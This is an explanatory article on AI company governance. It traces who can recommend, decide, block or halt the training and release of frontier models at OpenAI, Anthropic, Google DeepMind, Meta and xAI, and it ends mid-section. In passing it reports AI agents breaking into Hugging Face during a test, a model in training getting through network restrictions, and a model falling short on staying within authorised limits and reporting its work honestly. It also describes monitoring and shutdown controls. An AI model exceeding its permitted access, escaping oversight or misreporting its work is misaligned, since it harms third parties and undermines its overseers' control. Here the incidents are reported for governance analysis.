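# Who decides whether an AI model is released: shared leadership, founders and boards at AI companies

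## The decisions and the people who can make or stop them

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what a user had authorised and on how it reported its work back, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Under OpenAI's own rules, the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision on a release, not the head of safety systems. Press accounts, including Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, attribute the decision to withhold Astra only to the company. Who at the company was entitled to make it, and could anyone have overruled that person?

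The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly judge for themselves when a model is safe enough to sell. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that private companies should not have that responsibility at all. For now they do, so a good deal depends on their written release rules, how their executives divide authority, and who chooses their directors.

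### Five decisions inside one word

The word "release" covers several decisions that different people may make months apart. Strictly, a company releases a model when it makes it available outside the company, whether to selected customers, to the public, or to anyone who downloads its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model). Before that, the company decides whether to start or continue training the model and whether to let its own staff use it. These earlier decisions determine whether there is a model to release and how much harm it could do before release.

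Decisions about training continue after it starts. The most capable models, called frontier models, go through long runs of reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards success. Somebody can stop such a run at any point. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Astra news, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind. Continuing would then be a separate, documented decision. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

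Internal deployment begins when employees use a model for practical work, which can include building later models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explained in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that this raises the risk, because staff can give the model access to the wider internet, workplace messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in early September 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as people intend) that can block internal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this check separately from the safeguards for outside customers.

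A company can run most of the risk of a model without releasing it to customers. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Mint noted that many of the publicly known incidents of this sort involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. Rules that applied only to releases would not have covered those incidents.

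A company can release a model in stages and restrict some of its abilities even after general release. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

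Publishing a model's weights differs from other release decisions because nobody can undo it. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed the company's downloadable model in July 2025, he wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or switch the model off, but it can't do this to copies on other people's machines.

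OpenAI makes roughly these distinctions. In its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company separated research, internal deployment and external deployment, and said that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, also lists continued development, internal use and deployment separately, but a single finding that the remaining risk is acceptable can allow all three.

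### Why outsiders see less of a training halt

Outsiders can often tell when a company withholds a product, because a launch date passes or a developer conference goes by without the new model. Stopping a training run has no visible effect outside the company, because the run has no launch date or customers.

Most public information about OpenAI's training halts in 2026 comes from OpenAI. In August the company told a news outlet that it had paused internal activities on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the pause on that basis. In September a model in training got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IT之家, drawing on the company's November post, reported that this halt lasted 11 days. The Russian-language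 outlet The Insider, in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, reported that training resumed on 1 October and that this was the second pause in three months. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on OpenAI's statements, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Halts also vary widely in scope. The August pause covered only activities that failed a security rule, while the September one covered all training of the top models. According to The Insider, OpenAI has since built a system, Control Room, that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and a monitoring model can trigger it. The phrase "OpenAI paused training" could describe either an automatic stop to one job or an order to idle the most valuable training runs for a week and a half, but the order is much better evidence of who holds authority in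 the company.

Outside assessors may narrow the gap somewhat. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including the testing group METR, which will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. On those terms, an assessor could learn a fair amount about a model in training, but probably less about the argument among staff over whether to continue training it.

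### Safety frameworks and the four powers

Most of the written rules on these decisions are in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what must happen when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' frameworks, whose recurring elements include conditions for halting development and arrangements for accountability. The frameworks work through capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt.

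OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model at that level. But OpenAI wrote the framework, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the wording. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

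Four different powers bear on any decision to train, use or release a model. OpenAI supplies an example of each:

- The power to recommend: the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI staff, assesses a model's risks and advises management on safeguards.
- The power to decide: the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final call on a release.
- The power to block: the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can require it to halt a release.
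- The power to remove the decider: OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

A safety group that reviews every major model can't necessarily stop one, though people easily confuse the two powers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states explicitly that leadership can decide without the advisory group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The group's advice can still have some force, because the company commits to documenting the group's reasoning and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. Colleagues could therefore find out if an executive overrode it.

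*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the SSC can block even models that would otherwise meet the company's own safety thresholds. But the power to block a release depends on what a committee knows and when. A committee that hears of a release a week late can only try to reverse it, and it cannot do even that if the weights have been published. Dismissing a chief executive is a blunter measure still, because it does not stop any particular model. The dismissal also may not last. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

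### Who holds the powers

Among executives, the chief executive runs the company and answers to its board. A president usually ranks next, though the title alone doesn't show who approves a model. The head of research typically has a large say in what the company trains and how much computing power each project gets, and so may have more influence over whether training is halted than anyone in the safety department. OpenAI's rules let the chief executive designate someone else to make the final decision on a model, so any of these people could hold that power without a change to the rules. Safety staff test models and make the case for caution, but they work for the executives they advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its members, who serve one-year terms.

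The board of directors can hire and dismiss the chief executive. Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in the interests of those they serve rather than their own. In an ordinary company, they serve the company and its shareholders, who can sue if they think directors have sacrificed their returns. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

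Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". He explained that shareholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit, but that to his knowledge the public has no way to sue a board that did the opposite. A PBC director who wants to hold back a model therefore has legal cover, while the company's public purpose creates little legal risk for one who wants to release it.

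At AI companies, ordinary shareholders often don't choose the directors. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of OpenAI's business, appoints and can remove all of the business's directors, though it owns only 26% of it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and Stokel-Walker reported that the founders hold 50.1% of that vote.

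Founders often keep this sort of control through shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares. With one vote per share, the founder has 10% of the vote. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes to everyone else's 90, or about 53%, which is enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote alone. Such a shareholder need not have a formal role in approving a model, since control over who sits on the board may be enough.

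OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later added a for-profit arm. Investors in that arm accepted that a nonprofit board with no duty to raise profits would govern it. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation.

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI and set up their company as a public benefit corporation in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president for research and had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME. The founders added the trust in 2023, and the company's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026.

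### What an assessor asks, in order

Someone judging whether a company could stop an unsafe release can start with the documents and then look at conduct, which takes more research.

1. What do the written rules say? The assessor looks for the person with the final decision, separately for training, internal deployment and each kind of release, and checks the date of the text. Some documents leave the point open. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate at Anthropic to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

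2. Who shares power at the top? A rule that names the chief executive "or a designee" does not show who decides on the day, or what happens when two senior executives disagree.

3. Who can block? It matters whether that person or body hears of a decision before it takes effect, and whether its information comes from anyone other than the executives it is supposed to check.

4. Who can remove the decider, and who picked the people with that power? Anthropic's executives chose the first members of the trust that now appoints most of the board.

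5. What pushes towards release? Israel described a "very clear economic advantage" to having the best model on the market, and set it against the confidence that comes from longer testing. In a lawsuit of November 2026 the state of California alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development above safety, ITPro reported. No court had ruled on that claim when the state filed it.

6. What happened in past cases? A power that nobody has used may work or may not. Where somebody did stop a model, the assessor wants to know who it was, what it cost the company, and whether anyone outside can confirm the story. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, warned Stokel-Walker how hard it is to tell whether a company like OpenAI is well run, since the law makes it publish so little.

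## Tracing who decides in each company's written rules

Under OpenAI's written procedure, a worrying test result leads to two reports and goes through a staff committee before the signature that allows a release. The company set out the procedure in an appendix to the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The framework covers AI's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research itself. It concerns only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

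### From test result to signature at OpenAI

Staff first have to decide whether the framework applies. OpenAI includes every frontier model it plans to release, and agents it uses only internally if they represent a substantial advance. Publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment, since outsiders could then alter the model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision on whether the framework applies in doubtful cases.

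Staff then run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best software tools available. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. A high score isn't decisive, because the group also considers how sound the tests were. It can ask for slower, more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

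If the SAG finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI asks the group to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

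The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means one person, either the chief executive or someone he designates. That person makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The SAG's chair likewise makes any final decision the group needs. When the group's members disagree, a chair appointed by the eventual decider can therefore determine what advice the decider receives.

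The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But the appendix does not require the chief executive to wait for either before he signs. The SSC's explicit power to halt a release comes from OpenAI's later agreement with California's attorney general.

At the High level, OpenAI's rules for training and internal deployment depend on the type of danger. For cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use. For AI research, it requires only tighter security, even though a model that speeds up AI research would do much of that work inside the company. At the Critical level, the halt on further development applies in every category.

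### The update promised in August 2026

In the April 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it did. The old text was still in place when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The company promised new safeguards and a revised framework. Constantin reported that the new monitoring would add about 20% in computing overhead.

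The revision does not seem to have appeared in the following three months. On 19 November, Stokel-Walker still relied on the April 2025 framework to explain who decides at OpenAI. So when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it used rules it had described as due for replacement before that point.

OpenAI has since changed its practice. It now wants documentation for frontier training, ideally in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers would struggle to make theirs as rigorous as those in these industries. Some version of the requirement is already in force. According to The Insider, any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case,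 and the software that runs the model checks with the Control Room system before producing an answer. The system blocks the answer if someone has stopped the job.

This gives whoever approves safety cases considerable power over training, but OpenAI has described that person less precisely than the software. In its November post on managing risk from training to deployment, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The April 2025 text makes SAG review a standard step for each release within its scope. OpenAI could have chosen "may" because many research jobs are too small for a senior committee to want to review. The wording could also let OpenAI restart a major training run without the SAG, which a revised framework would need to rule out.

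### OpenAI's second rulebook

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It overlaps with the older framework, but the differences matter because the law applies to the newer one.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, called the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. It listed four commitments that the newer text lacks or weakens: halting development at the Critical level, working with outside testers, making the SAG responsible for key judgements, and covering models used internally.

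The loss of the halt rule is the most serious of these. OpenAI describes Tier 3, the top cyber level in the newer framework, in almost the same words as the Critical level in the older one. Reaching Critical triggers a halt to development, whereas reaching Tier 3 leads to a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it adds further protection. The newer framework allows development to continue when the risk is acceptable but has no rule that it must stop when the risk is not.

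The critics are also largely right about internal use. The newer framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, but it also covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around the company's oversight. The July attack on Hugging Face arguably fits that description, so the gap may be narrower than the critics suggest.

Their point about outside testers is weaker, because the older promise also depends on OpenAI's judgement. The newer text provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. Under the older Preparedness Framework, the company brings in outsiders if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. The newer framework mentions the SAG's recommendations and refers readers to the older appendix for details of who decides on deployment, so the chain from the SAG to the chief executive stays the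 same on paper.

The newer framework is broader in some respects. It covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the older document's threshold was thousands of deaths. It also adds harmful manipulation to the list of dangers and requires OpenAI to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. But it is weaker on whether anyone must stop a dangerous training run.

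Before this criticism appeared, OpenAI (2026) had written in its announcement of the newer Frontier Governance Framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. This explains why the documents differ, but it does not answer the critics' main worry. They worry that OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for failing to follow the Frontier Governance Framework, while the halt rule appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

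### Anthropic's two signatures

Under the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from October 2024, two people made the final decision together, unlike at OpenAI, where one person makes it. They were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to see that the company designs and follows the policy properly. Staff wrote them a report on a model's dangerous abilities, and they decided whether the model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough for release.

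Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer could consult experts inside and outside the company before deciding, and expected to do so when the stakes were high. If they decided to release a model, they had to share the decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before the release, but neither body had to approve it. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, and the company consulted the LTBT on them.

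Besides sharing in that decision, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions, ruled on how to interpret the policy, and told the board about breaches that posed serious risks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. He had the standing to resist a chief executive, though as a founder he also had a large stake in the company's success.

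Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on periodic Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety work. It dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, partly because competitors might not pause. The rewrite may also have changed the earlier division of roles, so an assessor should check whether the officer must still approve a release and whether the board and the LTBT still hear of it first.

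### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's framework gave the final decision to a named office more plainly than the 2025 frameworks of those three companies did.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework gave the decision to corporate bodies. When a model reached a threshold, staff prepared a safety case, and the model could be released only if the appropriate governance body judged the case adequate. The company's earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including its AGI Safety Council. The September framework also required safety case reviews for large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced abilities in AI research. At OpenAI's High level for AI research, only security rules cover such deployment. A council is harder for one executive to override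 quietly, but it is also harder for outsiders to hold responsible, since the framework did not show who sat on it or how it voted.

Meta's framework of February 2025 gave the decision to a central review team led by senior executives. If a model reached the critical risk level and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If a model reached the high level, Meta would not release it but could keep working on it. In both cases, Meta would restrict access to a small group of experts.

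xAI's framework of August 2025 assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers and set numerical targets for some tests, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers. It did not trace a path from those results to an executive's signature. A numerical target leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but someone still has to decide what happens when a model misses it.

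The table gives each company's arrangements under the version named. For Anthropic that is the version before the February 2026 rewrite.

| Company and text | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Internal deployment and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or a designee | The board can reverse a decision; the SSC can halt a release under a separate agreement | Covers some internal agents; requires a training halt at the Critical level |
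| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 | Staff, with expert advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Either of the two, by refusing approval; board and LTBT receive notice | Security rules protect models before release; limits on further training where safeguards fall short |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body, by rejecting the safety case | Covers large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research ability; mainly security measures in training |
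| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Staff who assess the risk | Review team led by senior executives | The same team | Restricts access at the high and critical levels; stops development at the critical level |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Risk owners | No single office set out | No separate body set out | Deals mainly with models in use |

In three of the five rows, the people who can block a release under the framework are the same people who decide on it. Their power to block has some value, but it offers no protection against a release they want.

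### A model at the highest cyber threshold

Suppose a model in training starts to find unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems and exploit them without human help. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the case would go as follows.

1. Someone has to test the model before training ends. OpenAI can choose a point during development for assessment if it forecasts a severe risk before release. If staff dispute whether the framework applies, the SAG rules on it, and the chair can settle the question alone.

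2. The SAG decides whether the evidence puts the model at the Critical level. The test scores inform the finding without dictating it. If members disagree, the chair's judgement settles this too.

3. The framework now requires a halt to development but doesn't name an official to order it. Since the chief executive or his designee makes all final decisions, the order presumably comes from that person.

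4. Training can resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The SAG advises on whether they do. The chief executive or designee decides.

5. Before a release, the SAG reviews the safeguards again. The chief executive or designee can follow its advice, reject it or act without it, and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf.

6. The board can reverse the decision, and the SSC can require OpenAI to halt the release. Neither power belongs to one person, but both depend on the directors learning of the decision in time.

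A single person can therefore decide the outcome at every stage before the last. The SAG chair can keep a model out of the Critical category, so the halt rule never applies. If the chair rates the model Critical, the chief executive can still restart training and approve the release.

Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, someone would first have had to decide whether to treat a model with the same test results as though it had crossed a threshold. That version set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research, but it listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, without a threshold that triggered set safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Officer ruled on how to interpret the policy, and so could have made that decision alone.

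If the officer had applied the full procedure, staff would have reported on the model's abilities and then on its safeguards. The chief executive and the officer would have had to agree both times, then inform the board and the LTBT before release. Once the procedure had begun, either of them could block a release, and approval required both. This is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement if the two are willing to disagree. The policy included no way to resolve a disagreement between them, and in practice the chief executive's rank might have decided it.

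### What makes the rules binding

A safety framework is a promise by the company that wrote it. Several laws now make parts of that promise legally binding, but they mostly let the company choose who decides whether to release a model.

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes SB 53 as the first U.S. law to regulate developers of frontier models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their internal governance for implementing it, and follow what they have published. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework gives the final decision to its chief executive, the company complies by letting the chief executive decide. The law makes it easier to penalize a company for departing from its written procedure than for having a poor one.

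OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document that counts under SB 53, refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance. The wording leaves unclear whether this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework. If it does, a release made without the chief executive's decision could be a violation. If the appendix is only background reading, OpenAI could change its internal chain of approval with less legal risk.

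The European code goes further by asking signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking the most serious risks to particular levels of the organisation. Signing is voluntary, but signatories use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, OpenAI gives risk oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. The framework does not give that board a veto over a release by the American parent, so the board's practical influence probably depends on what it can refuse to offer in Europe.

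New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, centres on published safety rules. A duty to publish a procedure does not by itself require a named official to approve a release or allow someone other than the chief executive to stop one, so an assessor reading the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 should look for any clause that does either.

Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so no regulator can enforce it. ITPro reported that OpenAI has linked its new outside assessors to the accord's requirement for independent assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought this plausibly met the accord but fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give such assessors the same access as employees.

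One of these assessors, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Publicity might embarrass an executive into caution, but Apollo has no vote on whether training continues.

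A court could gain more direct power over OpenAI's models. If California wins an injunction against the company, a judge could restrict how it trains and tests them, whatever the chief executive decides under OpenAI's own framework. The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business on 16 November 2026 under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, then missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

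### Where the wording gives way

Some of the most important terms in these documents are undefined. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level lasts until the company has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework illustrates safeguards for the High level but not for Critical, so the company has to write the standard when it most wants to resume work. Not For Private Gain argued, in the case of Astra, that OpenAI was improvising protections that should have existed in advance. Because the halt rule only requires safeguards to be "specified", a written plan could be enough to end the halt if the rule is read on its own. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards during development, which suggests that they must actually be working.

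The rules for the lower level, High, can also be ambiguous. For models with High cyber ability, the framework requires protection against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The neighbouring text describes this danger as arising together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, which OpenAI tracks separately. The safeguards could therefore apply to every model at the High level, on a strict reading, or only to those that can also act alone for long periods. OpenAI wrote the clause and was the first to interpret it. After it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, critics accused it of breaking California's law, and this clause was part of the argument.

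Because the chief executive can accept any remaining risk, he can approve a release without relying on ambiguity, even if he agrees with the SAG that safeguards are inadequate. The decision would follow the appendix's procedure even if it broke the framework's requirement for adequate safeguards. The framework better handles the case where a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only after it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions would give outsiders something to check. The framework doesn't require the chief executive to announce that he has overruled the SAG when he uses his general power to accept risk.

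Companies can also change the rules after an event has exposed a problem. That is better than never changing them, but a company under pressure to resume training is a poor judge of how strict the next version should be. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks lets an outside body refuse a change. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight". The public may learn of them up to 30 days later. For changes to the Preparedness Framework, the SAG makes a recommendation and the chief executive or his designee decides, as with decisions on models.

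## How AI companies divide authority among their top executives

Co-leadership means any arrangement in which two or more executives share top authority, whether or not they have the title of co-CEO. At OpenAI, neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, has that title, and the company never announced that they would share power. Altman still has the final say on releases, but by the end of August 2026 Brockman ran OpenAI's products, computing infrastructure and most of its commercial business. Brockman's role grew as other executives fell ill, left or changed jobs.

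### How Brockman's job grew in 2026

Brockman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 after serving as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. At the start of 2026 he worked mainly on computing infrastructure. Fidji Simo, a former head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, ran products and much of the business, latterly as "CEO of AGI deployment". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.)

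In March, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. Safety reportedly moved to the research organisation under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Brockman's side of the company. Until then, Altman, who had the final say on releases, had also directly supervised the people most likely to warn him against one.

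Simo went on medical leave in early April. In the same reshuffle, Brad Lightcap, the long-serving chief operating officer, moved to special projects and reported directly to Altman, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). Brockman looked after products in Simo's absence. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, chief financial officer Sarah Friar, and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser shared business operations, according to AIChief's *OpenAI reshuffles leaders to conquer AI agent race*.

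OpenAI made Brockman's product role official on 15 May. The company confirmed the change to Wired and said it still expected Simo to return, according to the Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who had led the coding tool Codex, took charge of the central product effort under Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*. Brockman also gained the company's "scaling" arm. Parekh (2026), summarising a Verge article in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, described this as virtually every part of the commercial operation.

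Simo stepped down in July without coming back, citing a chronic illness, and became an adviser. OpenAI did not replace her, and by then CNBC was calling Brockman the second-in-command, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) noted. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left that month. In a memo, Chen made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems and put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took a new post covering both research and safety.

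Dresser and Lightcap left in August. Brockman announced that Dali Rajic, former president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, would succeed Dresser. On 17 August, Brockman told CNBC that the departures looked dramatic only because people watch OpenAI so closely, and said, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant", according to Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*.

Descriptions of his job have varied. The Information's chart of OpenAI's leaders, last updated on 16 July, listed him as reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. By late August, Parekh was calling him the boss of day-to-day operations. The chart's description was probably already going out of date when it was last updated. CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není* reported that he oversaw nearly 1,500 people in the product and infrastructure groups, which would be about a third of the company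 if the figure is comparable with The Information's count of 4,500 employees.

He has kept the same title as his duties have changed. He was still president in December 2026, when he wrote in a memo to staff that revenue would be the company's most important business metric, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*.

### Who answers for what at OpenAI

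The table compares the start of 2026 with December.

| Area | Start of 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Simo | Brockman, with Sottiaux leading the central product effort |
| Sales and other commercial work | Simo, Lightcap and Dresser | Brockman, with Rajic as chief revenue officer |
| Research | Jakub Pachocki and Chen | Pachocki and Chen |
| Safety | Heidecke, with Altman directly overseeing the teams | Glaese, under Chen; Jain heads safety systems |
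| Security | Altman directly oversaw the teams | Reportedly Brockman's side; Sottiaux leads the security drive that began in August |
| Final decision on a release | Altman or his designee | Altman or his designee |

If Chen's safety staff want to hold back a model that Brockman wants to sell, Altman decides. Altman would also prevail if he and Brockman disagreed, since Brockman answers only to him, unless the board stepped in. Formally, then, OpenAI has one leader and a very powerful deputy.

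Altman's right to designate someone else makes the deputy more important. If he chose Brockman, the person responsible for revenue would also be accepting the risk. He could also choose Chen. OpenAI has not publicly named a standing designee, so an assessor should ask who signed for each recent model.

The March change also lengthened the route bad news takes to the chief executive. Under the reporting lines in Chen's memo, Jain reports to Glaese, Glaese to Chen, and Chen to Altman. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) offers a shorter route because its recommendation goes straight to whoever decides. Informal messages matter too. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), Altman recalled that a member of the safety or security staff wrote to him about the Hugging Face attack and said they had seen nothing like it in their career. An incident on that scale will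 reach the chief executive under any reporting structure, but a tester's doubt about an ambiguous result has to pass through three managers first.

Pachocki and Chen lead research at OpenAI. Pachocki succeeded the co-founder Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024, and Chen became chief research officer in March 2025. Pachocki sets the long-term research direction, while Chen manages the teams. Together they have more day-to-day influence than Brockman over what OpenAI trains, and therefore over whether to halt training. The Preparedness Framework gives neither of them a vote, and OpenAI has published no rule for what happens if they disagree about stopping a run.

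### What is known of differences over safety

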